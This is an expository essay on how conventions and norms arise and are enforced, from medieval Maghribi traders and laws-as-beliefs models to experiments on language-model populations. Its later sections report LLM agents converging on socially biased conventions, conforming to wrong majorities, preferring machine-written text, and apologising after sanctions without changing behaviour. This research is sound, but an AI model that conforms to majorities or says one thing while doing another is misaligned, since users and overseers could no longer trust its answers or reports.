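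Suppose instead that everyone expects only the cheated merchant and those close to him to react, a belief Greif calls "individualistic". The cheater's prospects elsewhere are then as good as anyone's, so an uninvolved merchant has no reason to avoid him, and the belief is again correct. Either belief can hold under the same temptations and distances. Greif thinks the Maghribis held the collectivist belief and twelfth-century Genoese merchants held the individualistic one, which led the Genoese to rely more on courts.

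Greif's direct evidence comes from the letters. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) reviews five cases. In one, traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that no one would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concludes that he later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. In another case, around 1040, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of Tunisia was accused of failing to hand over the revenue from a sale. He reported that people became hostile and that those who owed him money withheld it. In a third, Khallūf ben Mūsā sold another merchant's pepper at a low price and his own later at a higher one. He shared the gain, though he had no legal duty to and already planned to reduce his dealings with that merchant. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his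 reputation with everyone else.

Greif's model also predicts that if the whole group punishes cheating, a trader who invests through agents himself makes a safer agent, because others can keep the money he has invested through them if he cheats. Greif found that 71 percent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his records acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. News about other traders' conduct should also be more valuable when the whole group punishes cheating, and about 15 percent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns how other traders behaved. A historian who read thousands of sixteenth-century letters in one Genoese archive found none that told outsiders the details of a deal, but this is weak evidence about Genoa four hundred years earlier.

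In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie called Greif's account untenable. They argued that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with distant agents. They accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which contributed to informal enforcement. They also objected to Greif's method because, if a perfect threat never has to be carried out, a scholar could claim that any institution existed and treat the lack of evidence as proof that it worked.

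Greif replied that a model's fit with the facts is not sufficient evidence, so he had also tested its further predictions. He disputed his critics' claim that someone accused Abūn in a court of law, because the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. In all the works they cited, he found at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agents' conduct. In a collection of 745 documents, at most six were court papers about trade disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie had anticipated the point about numbers, arguing that the synagogue's store would have missed cases in Muslim courts, whose records were in Arabic script. Greif responded that the store contains many Arabic documents, including legal ones that show Maghribis using Muslim courts for other business.

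The letters support Greif's claim that traders reacted to disputes in which they had no part. His count of lawsuits is less useful because, as he points out, lawsuits are rare both where a court is useless and where it is so effective that nobody dares to cheat. The limits on what the Jewish court could do are better evidence. It struggled to pursue agents who moved abroad, and it awarded neither damages nor interest. One merchant went to court in 1085 over a partnership formed about ten years earlier, after his partner had avoided him the whole time. The contrast with Genoa is harder to establish because many of the surviving records there are notarised contracts, which make law look important.

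Greif and his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, disagree less than their language suggests. According to Greif in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the legal system was the main means of enforcement, but by 2012 they described a combination of law and reputation. Greif says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. The two sides still disagree about how much law and reputation each contributed, and whether the mixture differed from the one in Europe.

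### Law as a set of beliefs

Courts were also part of the reputation system. Greif notes that they made cheating public and helped define what counted as cheating. When his neighbours turned against him, Yaḥyā wrote that his only wish was "to be cleared". He needed the judge to change what other traders believed about him.

A modern court has police officers and jailers to carry out its orders, but they too decide what to do partly based on what they expect others to do. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) concludes that a law is cheap talk, the game theorist's term for statements that bind nobody and do not directly affect anyone's payoffs. After legislators pass a law against theft, people can still take someone else's property, and others can still lock them up for it, just as they could before. The law can change behaviour only if it changes what people expect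 each other to do.

The main example is a tax of exactly 12.27 percent of income. With such a law in place, people pay because they expect the authorities to prosecute anyone who doesn't. Judges convict evaders and jailers lock them up because each expects trouble for refusing. But everyone could behave the same way without the law. If taxpayers, judges and jailers all acted as if it existed, none of them would gain by being the only one to stop.

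People have sometimes followed laws that were no longer in force. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there continued to apply Mexican law for a long time. More often, people ignore laws that are still in force. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and officials did nothing.

The economist Kaushik Basu makes a similar argument in *The republic of beliefs*, a 2015 World Bank paper that he expanded into a book in 2018. The paper begins with a common complaint in developing countries that laws look good on paper but have no effect. According to Odorović's (2020) review of the book, Basu blames economists for treating officials as robots who automatically enforce whatever the law requires. He makes the police officer a player in the game. His example has one equilibrium in which citizens defect and the officer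 does nothing, and another in which citizens cooperate and the officer stands ready to enforce the law. The law works as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it. Like the hypothetical road law in section 2, a law fails if citizens do better by ignoring it, and Basu adds that it also fails if officials do better by ignoring it.

Mailath and colleagues use a speed limit to show how words alone can affect behavior. Let x be the share of drivers who obey the limit. A driver gains 1 by speeding but faces an expected fine of 2x, because she is more likely to be caught when few others speed. She is therefore better off speeding if fewer than half of the drivers obey. As a result, either everyone obeys or everyone speeds, depending on which they expect the others to do.

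Drivers may also be unsure how many others are reckless. Suppose that reckless drivers speed whatever others do, and that they make up either one third or two thirds of the population. A prudent driver at first gives the lower figure a one in four chance. Her own prudence is evidence for the lower figure and raises its chance to two in five. Even if all prudent drivers obeyed, she would expect x, the share who obey, to be 2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15. Because this is just under half, she and every other prudent driver speed, even though two thirds of the population may be willing to slow down.

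A court that knows the true share of prudent drivers can help by announcing a limit only when they are in the majority. They would then know that x can reach two thirds and would obey. But if the court values safety highly enough, it will also want to announce a limit when most drivers are reckless. If it announced a limit in both cases, drivers would learn nothing from the announcement and would go back to speeding. In this example, the court keeps its authority only if it doesn't issue orders that too few people would follow.

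Odorović objects that this approach leaves the officer without a motive. A superior might discipline him for ignoring drivers who break the legal limit, but it is hard to see why a superior would do so if there were no legal limit. If he can be disciplined only when there is a law, the law has changed his payoffs after all.

This is correct for a model that contains only the officer and the drivers. But the officer's superior, who disciplines him, also chooses what to do and expects something from the people above her. In a model that includes all of them, the law changes only what they expect of each other. They could in principle punish officers over an unwritten limit, but without a public text they would have no practical way to settle on the same number. Odorović is right that a model with every official in it soon becomes unmanageable, so analysts will often have to treat some people's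 behaviour as fixed.

Conscience is a more serious problem for the theory. Some people obey a law because they would feel guilty if they broke it, whatever anyone else did. Mailath and colleagues concede that this is "undoubtedly correct to some extent" but leave it out of their analysis. Late in his book, Basu also accepts that a law can change people's preferences, which Odorović considers a sharp break with the book's earlier argument.

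In the speed-limit example, a driver who feels no guilt obeys once she expects 50 percent of the others to obey. If guilt takes 0.4 from the pleasure of speeding, 30 percent is enough. If it takes away more than 1, she obeys even if no one else does. So the strict claim that laws work only through expectations about others is false. But guilt may itself depend on such expectations, since few people in Connecticut can have felt guilty about breaking a law that everyone around them ignored.

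### How institutions change from within

An institution can end even though, in equilibrium, nobody gains by being the first to depart from it. A war or an invention can upset it from outside. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004), Greif and the political scientist David Laitin explained how an institution can also bring about its own end. At any moment, people take conditions such as their wealth or the strength of rival families as fixed. Over the years, the behaviour that an institution encourages may alter these conditions, which Greif and Laitin call quasi-parameters. An institution reinforces itself if it gradually widens the range of circumstances in which people have reason to follow it, and undermines itself if it narrows that range.

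The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates both. With the original payoffs, d had to be at least 0.5. Suppose that years of cooperation make the partners better at working together, so that each now gets 4 instead of 3 when both cooperate. The minimum d falls to 0.25, so cooperation would survive even if the agents became much less patient. Suppose instead that the partners use their profits to become independent, so that each gets 2 instead of 1 after cooperation breaks down. The minimum then rises to about 0.67, and two agents with d at 0.6 who would have cooperated at the start would no longer do so.

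In the second case, an observer would see full cooperation while the minimum rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and then a collapse. Cooperation might last a while longer, because people who have always followed a pattern don't constantly recalculate whether it still benefits them.

Greif and Laitin compare Genoa with Venice. The *podestà* described in section 2 kept the peace in Genoa by making it too risky for either clan to attack the other. But each clan still had good reason to gather arms and followers in case the arrangement failed, which made it harder for him to maintain the balance of power between them. Venice limited what any clan could gain by controlling the city's ruler, the doge, and gave citizens a share in the profits of trade whatever their clan. Membership of a powerful clan became less useful, so the clans grew weaker and had less to gain from seizing power.

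The Maghribi coalition changed with its members' social ties. In Egypt, they married into local Jewish trading families, which let them move more of their trade toward the Syrian coast. Greif observes that many ties with outsiders would weaken collective punishment. An agent who can easily find work outside the group has less reason to fear that its members will shun him.

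## How agents settle on a convention without a designer

The Maghribi traders already expected each other to shun cheaters. In a new group, nobody knows what to expect and each member sees only its own dealings with a few others, but the group can still settle on a single convention. Economists and computer scientists worked out in the 1990s how this happens among very simple agents, and more recent experiments have produced conventions this way among language models.

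### Learning from a few past encounters

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) introduced the standard model, called adaptive play. In each round, randomly chosen members of a large population play the same game. Each player learns how a few past rounds went, expects people to keep behaving that way, and chooses the best response. The players need no common knowledge and only a little rationality.

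Suppose drivers in a new town can learn which side of the road to use only from the last twenty choices anyone made, and each driver hears of only five of them. If twelve of the twenty were "left", most drivers will hear mostly of left and keep left, but some will happen to hear mostly of right and keep right. The mix drifts until eventually all twenty choices are the same. From then on, every driver hears of only that side and uses it, so the mix stops changing.

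Early accidents decide which convention takes hold, so neighbouring places can end up with different ones. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) gives the example of the New South Wales and Victoria railways, which had until recently used different gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

Young then lets people make occasional mistakes, which can tip a population from one convention to another. Some conventions are much easier to tip than others. Suppose two firms exchanging data each gain 2 if both use format A, 1 if both use B, and nothing if their formats differ. In a population that uses B, a firm that samples ten past choices will switch if at least four of them are A, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. In a population that uses A, it will switch only if at least seven are B. If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, seven mistakes close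 together are very roughly a million times rarer than four. In the long run the population therefore spends nearly all its time on A, even if it started on B. Young proved that when mistakes are rare enough, one equilibrium typically prevails, and showed how to calculate which one.

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, applied a related model to property in marriage. A man and a woman each propose an arrangement and get nothing if their proposals differ. Joint ownership gives each of them 3, while sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other 1. Where husbands own everything, a woman does better to propose joint ownership once more than a quarter of men propose it, or to propose owning everything herself once more than a sixth of men propose that. Where couples own property jointly, a person does better to propose being sole owner only if more than three eighths of the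 other sex would propose the same arrangement. Joint ownership is therefore the hardest of the three conventions to displace.

Young warns against taking this result too literally. In eighteenth-century Britain, people did expect wives to cede control of their property to their husbands. The model assumes that both sides are equally free to refuse, and it describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. According to research reviewed in Arieli and Young's *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, populations can converge faster when members respond only to their neighbours in a network.

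### Agents that remember only their own results

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how a designer could get machines to agree about things that don't exist yet. In their example, robots have been working in a plant for five years when new parts arrive. Either of two attachment widgets will do, but robots that choose different ones face a costly conversion when they join their parts. The designer couldn't have told the robots which widget to use, because nobody had invented the widgets when the robots were designed. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore looked for a rule that refers only to how well an agent's own choices have worked, not to particular options or agents.

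Under their rule, an agent switches to another option if it remembers a higher total payoff from that option than from its current one. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch. A robot that starts with widget A and fails to match has a total of −1 from A and 0 from B, so it switches to B. It switches back to A only if its total from B falls below −1.

They proved that if agents following this rule keep meeting at random, the probability that they have reached a convention approaches certainty, and that once they reach one, they never leave it. The proof also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agents end up cooperating although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. This is possible because the rule only compares past totals, and defectors lose points whenever they meet each other. The agents never consider what they would gain by defecting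 now, so a single agent that did could exploit all the others. In simulations, cooperation also took too long to emerge to be of much practical use.

Agents in the coordination game, by contrast, converged almost as fast as any such rule allows. An agent that starts with the wrong option cannot find out until it has taken part in at least one meeting, which limits how fast the group can converge. If agents meet in random pairs, the number of meetings needed for everyone to take part at least once grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents. By this measure, each agent in a group of 10,000 needs only about twice as many meetings as an agent in a group of 100.

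More memory did not always help agents agree. Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 simulations of 800 meetings among 100 agents. When the agents remembered everything, more than 85 percent of them agreed by the end in 3,010 runs. When they erased their memory each time they switched behaviour, that many agreed in 3,298 runs. Old results can mislead an agent because the others have changed their behaviour since.

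### Twenty-four language models and ten letters

Young, like Shoham and Tennenholtz, wrote the rules by which the agents in his model choose. Nobody wrote such a rule for language models, so we need an experiment to find out whether a group of them would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran one in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), using the naming game, in which agents try to pick the same name for something.

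Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points, and included an instruction to maximise its own total. The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter could gain an advantage from its position.

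The prompt described a hundred-round game against one partner, "Player 2", and did not mention a group, although the partner kept changing. So if a convention formed, no agent had aimed for it or knew that it existed, whereas Lewis's definition requires common knowledge.

Conventions still formed with all four models. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled by round 15, while groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round contains as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, fifteen rounds are 360 meetings, or 30 for each agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds, and groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also converged.

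### Preferences that no single agent has

Some letters won much more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. Part of the reason is that individual agents prefer certain letters. When the whole alphabet was available, Llama 3 agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A. The main experiment used ten letters that did not include A, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still had some initial preferences among them. The researchers detected no initial preferences in Claude or Llama 2 agents, but groups of those agents still favoured certain letters.

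To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. No model showed a significant preference for either letter in its first move. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents, 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents, and 26 of 40 groups of Claude agents. The Claude result is only weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

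The Llama 3.1 agents' bias toward M first appeared in the third meeting, among agents that had failed to match twice. Before that, the agents treated the two letters alike. An agent that matched in its first meeting chose the same letter again about 99 percent of the time, and one that failed switched about 97 percent of the time. But after two failures, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Across the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose from about one half to 56 percent. Agents then met partners who chose M more often, matched on it more often, and so repeated it more often.

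A developer who tested one agent's first move would not have detected the bias. It was a property of the individual model, but it appeared only after particular histories, which the group's interactions produced.

The models may have read about such games in training, which could help explain why they repeat a successful choice but can't easily explain which option wins. When the researchers replaced the letters with pairs of random six-character strings between which a Llama 3 agent was initially neutral, groups still favoured one string over the other.

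### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter. They then replaced some agents with "committed" ones, which always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would convert the rest.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
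|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. For three of the models, the letter that groups tended to choose was harder to overturn. For Claude's groups, which had shown the weakest preference, both letters were equally hard to overturn.

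The zero for Llama 3.1 means that groups left Q without any outside push. Under the game's payoffs, everyone playing Q is as good an equilibrium as everyone playing M. But these agents sometimes tried M anyway, and once a few had, the group switched to M. Predicting whether a convention will last among language models therefore requires knowing both the game's equilibria and how the particular model responds to its history.

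The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. The Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran each kind of trial with them only three times. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds for current models could be quite different.

### What changes in larger groups

Three of the same researchers later worked on *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), which kept the payoffs and the five-meeting memory but had agents choose between two words. The study used eleven word pairs, many of them socially sensitive, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

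In groups of 24, interaction affected the agents' initial preferences in three different ways, which the researchers illustrated with Llama and GPT-4o:

- With "American" and "Mexican", it amplified an existing preference for "Mexican".
- With "White" and "African", it created a preference for "African" among agents that had started out neutral.
- With "straight" and "gay", it reversed a preference, so that agents which had leaned toward "straight" mostly settled on "gay".

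The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but the QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Running thousands of language models through thousands of meetings would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the large populations. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, counting the empty one. The researchers made a table of how likely the model was to choose each word after each history, and the simulated agents drew their choices from this table instead of querying the model.

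The method seems sound for this game. In three cases, the researchers also ran groups of live models, and the simulations closely matched the results. They also compared the recorded probabilities for 64 histories with a live model's choices. The difference was statistically significant for four histories, when chance alone would produce about three. But the table works only because the agents' choices depend on so little information. An agent that could write messages or remember a whole conversation would have far too many possible histories to list.

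As the simulated populations grew, the same word won more often. Above a certain size, it won every time the group converged. That threshold was only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size could also change the direction of the bias. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this preference.

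In a small group, a couple of lucky early matches can carry a word to victory before the agents' slight tendencies have much effect. In a large group, luck in one pair cancels out luck in another, and the tendencies decide. Flint and colleagues described this limit with an equation for the share of agents in each memory state. If x_k is the share in state k, it changes at the rate

Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j) − x_k,

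where the sum runs over all pairs of states, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first part counts arrivals in state k and the second counts departures. Nothing in the equation is random, so a very large population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

The equation also shows that for GPT-4o and Phi-4, either word in each of the eleven pairs would be stable if everyone already used it. Large populations never reach the losing word by themselves, but someone who started a group on that word could expect it to stay. For some of Llama's pairs, the losing word is unstable, so a small disturbance would end its use. Large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more" often failed to settle on either word.

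In Young's model, mistakes determine which convention prevails in the very long run. In Flint and colleagues' populations, the selection happens while the first convention is forming, because quirks in how the AI model processes its history favor one word, even though both earn the same reward.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments in which agents respond to the balance of opinion in their group, and separates the majority's influence from the agents' own leaning toward one opinion. In tests with Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own leaning tended to matter less. So larger groups may be somewhat more likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members would not choose alone. This doesn't contradict the naming-game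 results, where agents see only their own partners and start without a majority to follow.

### Three tests for a norm

A group of agents can behave alike for reasons unrelated to norms. In a dry landscape, every animal drinks at the same water hole because there is no other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish norms from other shared behavior without looking inside the agents. It adapts the method from research on animals, where definitions based on human psychology can miss norms that other species sustain by different means. Such definitions could also miss norms among language models.

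They propose three tests, to be applied in order:

1. Do the members of the group become more alike in some respect?
2. Does the pattern disappear if members can no longer affect what is at stake for each other? A pattern that outlasts its enforcement still counts if the same community once enforced it.
3. If the group starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on something different?

A stake here is anything an agent acts as if it cares about, such as points, money or standing in a group. The third test reflects the fact that norms are arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge illustrate this with Young's data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village split the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

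The naming game with 24 agents passes all three tests, in their view. Agents converge on a letter, an agent that fails to match can make its partner lose points, and different runs produce different letters. The game passes the third test only weakly, because of the collective bias. The second result comes from the game's design rather than from an experiment. A researcher could test it by giving agents the same score whether or not they matched. If the agents still converged, a habit of copying would be enough to explain the convention.

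Anagnou and Salge also use "norm" broadly. By Bicchieri's definition, the shared letter is only a convention, because no agent thinks that others ought to use it. Both agents lose 50 points when their letters don't match, but neither is punishing the other for a violation.

Above Flint and colleagues' size threshold, the same game fails the third test because every run ends with the same word. Anagnou and Salge call this "social scaffolding", a pattern that the members maintain but that could not have turned out differently. It seems odd for a practice to stop being a norm because more agents joined. Lewis required only an alternative that people would follow if others did, and for GPT-4o such an alternative exists at any size. The stricter test helps predict what a new group will do, but Lewis's condition is more informative for someone who wants to change what an existing group does, because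 it shows whether another convention would last.

The speed race among trading firms is a clearer case of social scaffolding. When prices change in one market, the fastest firm profits by trading in another before prices there adjust. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms become alike in pursuing speed, and each does so only because its rivals do, so the race passes the first two tests. It fails the third because restraint would last only until one firm invested in speed, and the others have no way to punish that firm. Pricing algorithms, which can punish each other, settle on different prices in different runs. Economists who studied the race in 2015 concluded that continuous trading causes it and that holding frequent auctions instead would end it.

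Language models can also conform to a majority. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, a model received a transcript in which several participants all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly by itself. When the model then had to answer the question, it switched to the wrong answer in many cases, and it did so more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

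The model's answers move toward the group's, so the first test is satisfied. But the other participants are lines of text that the experimenters wrote in advance. They can't respond to the model, so nobody in the experiment maintains the pattern. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the pattern is not a norm and call it an "emulated regularity". The model learned from text written by people who faced real social pressure, and it reproduces their behaviour without that pressure.

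### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

A model may act as if agreement matters because the prompt sets stakes or because the model inherits them from training, a distinction Anagnou and Salge draw. The prompt sets the naming game's 100 points, so they exist only while the instructions are in the model's context. Their effects are fairly predictable because the experimenter chose them. Inherited stakes persist across tasks, and developers tend to discover them afterwards because nobody puts them there on purpose.

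In the conformity experiments, some models conformed even though the prompt offered no reward for agreeing, which suggests that they inherited a stake in agreement. That stake seems to come from the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of human text, because additional training to follow instructions sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The additional training made only a slight difference in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with.

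A model could also agree with a majority because it thinks the others are well informed, even with no social stake in agreeing. In 2026, Bito and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from the social one by having models vote in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Models conformed more when the prompt described the others as having extra information. They also conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models responded to social cues like these. Such models could sustain a norm if other agents could actually reward or punish them for disagreeing.

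Agents can inherit stakes other than a concern for people's approval. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, language models chose between human-written and machine-written versions of product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. No points depended on the choice, but the models picked the machine-written version more often than human judges did. The evidence for a stake in survival is weaker. In one simulation, agents were told only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, only a third of GPT-4o agents carried it out. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model has learned from human text to associate death with things to avoid, which does not require a survival instinct.

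Outside the laboratory, agents rarely receive a table of payoffs. A purchasing agent may be told to "get a good deal" from a supplier's agent, while its training inclines it to be helpful to whoever it deals with. How it weighs the two depends on the model, so an analyst can't predict from payoffs alone which conventions a group of such agents will settle on. The same applies to coding agents that develop shared habits while working on the same software.

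Anagnou and Salge propose to study inherited stakes by giving the same task with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after their later stages of training. For systems already in use, researchers could reconstruct an earlier moment from the logs, cut the channels through which agents affect each other, and see whether the pattern persists. All these studies would have to measure what agents do rather than what they say, because a language model that receives a sanction may apologise and promise to change but carry on as before.

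## How a community punishes violations, and who pays for it

A convention can last without punishment, but cooperation in a social dilemma usually depends on it. Two agents that keep meeting can punish each other. In a large community, a defector and its victim may never meet again, so other agents have to punish the defector, even though they lost nothing from the defection and may lose something by punishing it.

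### Punishment by strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own past dealings. It does this through contagion, in which an agent that sees anyone defect starts defecting against everyone. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) describes contagion as a form of collective punishment. Suppose one of a hundred agents defects. In the next round, the defector and its victim both defect against new partners, which can make four defectors, then eight a round later. After seven rounds at the earliest, the whole community is defecting and the first defector has nobody left to exploit. An agent that foresees this and cares enough about the future will not defect.

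The threat is credible only if a victim prefers to respond by defecting against others, even though absorbing the loss could keep cooperation alive a little longer. According to *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of Northwestern University slides, Kandori's version requires an implausibly large loss from cooperating with a defector once the group is large. Contagion also punishes innocent agents, and Kandori warned that "a little bit of noise" would cause cooperation to break down completely. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a modified version can survive occasional mistakes if the agents are patient enough, but he conceded that it would not survive a single player who always defected.

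Sugaya and Wolitzky study communities in which some players always defect. They prove that if agents are anonymous and nobody can predict the number of constant defectors, cooperation falls toward zero as the group grows, no matter how patient the agents are. A normal agent could also defect constantly, and it refrains only if one more defector would noticeably reduce the cooperation it receives. In a large group with an uncertain number of defectors, one more makes little difference. Smaller groups do better because they may contain no constant defector. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of being one, the best group size is on the order of twenty.

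Agents that can recognise each other can punish individual defectors, but news of who defected spreads slowly if agents learn it only from their own meetings. Let N be the number of agents and d, as before, the weight on the next round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible when (1 − d) × √N is large. If agents can talk before each meeting and share blacklists of known defectors, cooperation is possible as long as (1 − d) × log N is small. For 10,000 agents, √N is 100 and log N is about 9, so sharing blacklists greatly reduces the patience agents need.

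Kandori's other main result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. The community therefore needs somebody to keep the labels up to date.

### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, gave this job to a judge. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more, and no two traders ever meet twice. If traders know nothing about their partners' pasts, they all cheat. The judge, called the law merchant, keeps records but has no police to enforce a ruling. Each round has five steps:

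1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can pay to appeal, but only after having made the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages.
5. The cheater pays or refuses, and the judge records a refusal.

Traders deal honestly only if both have made the inquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment.

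In one of their numerical examples, cheating brings 7 instead of 1, a gain of 6. Damages cost the cheater 6, but half of that is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of appealing. The inquiry costs a third of a point, so a trader in good standing earns two thirds of a point per round. With d at 0.9, all future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6. The cheater therefore gains nothing by cheating, whether he pays the damages or refuses. Lower damages would make cheating profitable and appeals pointless, while higher damages would make a cheater prefer to leave the market.

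If everyone follows these strategies, nobody appeals, so the only running cost is the inquiry fee. A trader who pays it helps the whole community, because a cheater with an unpaid judgment then finds no honest partners. Traders also have a selfish reason to pay, since a trader who skips the inquiry cannot appeal and can expect the partner to cheat.

The fees also give the judge a reason to be honest. Suppose the judge threatens to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. If traders expect one bribe to lead to endless demands, they will refuse and sit out the round, and the judge loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop the judge from accepting money to hide a real judgment.

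Their model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs. The fairs did not require merchants to make inquiries, but served the same purpose by keeping out anyone with an unpaid judgment. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs and that merchants had no private system of enforcement. If they are right, the fairs are a poor example of the model, but its logic still holds for traders beyond any state's reach.

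### The cost of punishing

Many groups have no judge, so their members have to punish violators themselves. In a group of ten, for example, suppose a member gains 4 points by breaking the norm. Any other member can punish the violator by giving up 1 point to make the violator lose 2. Two punishers cancel out the gain exactly, so three are enough to deter violations.

Even so, if each member still breaks the norm by mistake in 5 percent of rounds, a punisher sees on average 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 violations per round by the other nine and gives up 0.45 points to punish them. A member who follows the norm but never punishes gets the same protection without giving up those points, which is called second-order free-riding.

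If members copy whoever is doing best, the number of punishers declines. At first nobody notices, because violations stay unprofitable while at least three punishers remain. A violator breaks even when two are left and gains 2 when only one is left, at which point the norm collapses.

A punisher who considers future rounds might keep punishing. Suppose each violation takes 1 point from every other member. If one of the last three punishers quits to save 0.45 points per round, and all the other members start violating the norm, she loses 9 points per round. But this gives her a reason to continue only if she knows she is one of the last three, and even then she would prefer that someone else take her place.

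Punishers lose much less when defending an established norm than when introducing a new one, because there are fewer violations to punish. If each of the other nine members breaks the norm in 1 percent of rounds, a punisher loses 0.09 per round on average, compared with 9 if all nine break it every round.

### Punishing those who do not punish

The group could also punish members who let a violation pass. If this again takes 1 from the punisher and 2 from the punished member, a single critic is enough to make a member who never punishes lose 0.9 per round, twice what she saves by not punishing. But the critic loses 0.45 per round and would be better off leaving it to somebody else.

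The free-riding problem has moved up a level and become smaller. Suppose each member fails to punish violators 5 percent of the time. Of the eight members besides the violator and the critic, an average of 0.4 then fail to punish each violation. The critic loses 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 per round by punishing these failures. The loss is even smaller at the next level, so a weak additional motive, such as a habit of doing what others do, could be enough to support the whole arrangement.

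All this assumes that most members already punish. A lone punisher among nine members who always break the norm would lose 9 per round by punishing the violations and another 72 by punishing the eight others who ignored each violation. Members also have to tell who failed to punish, which is harder than spotting a violation because someone who did nothing may not have seen the violation.

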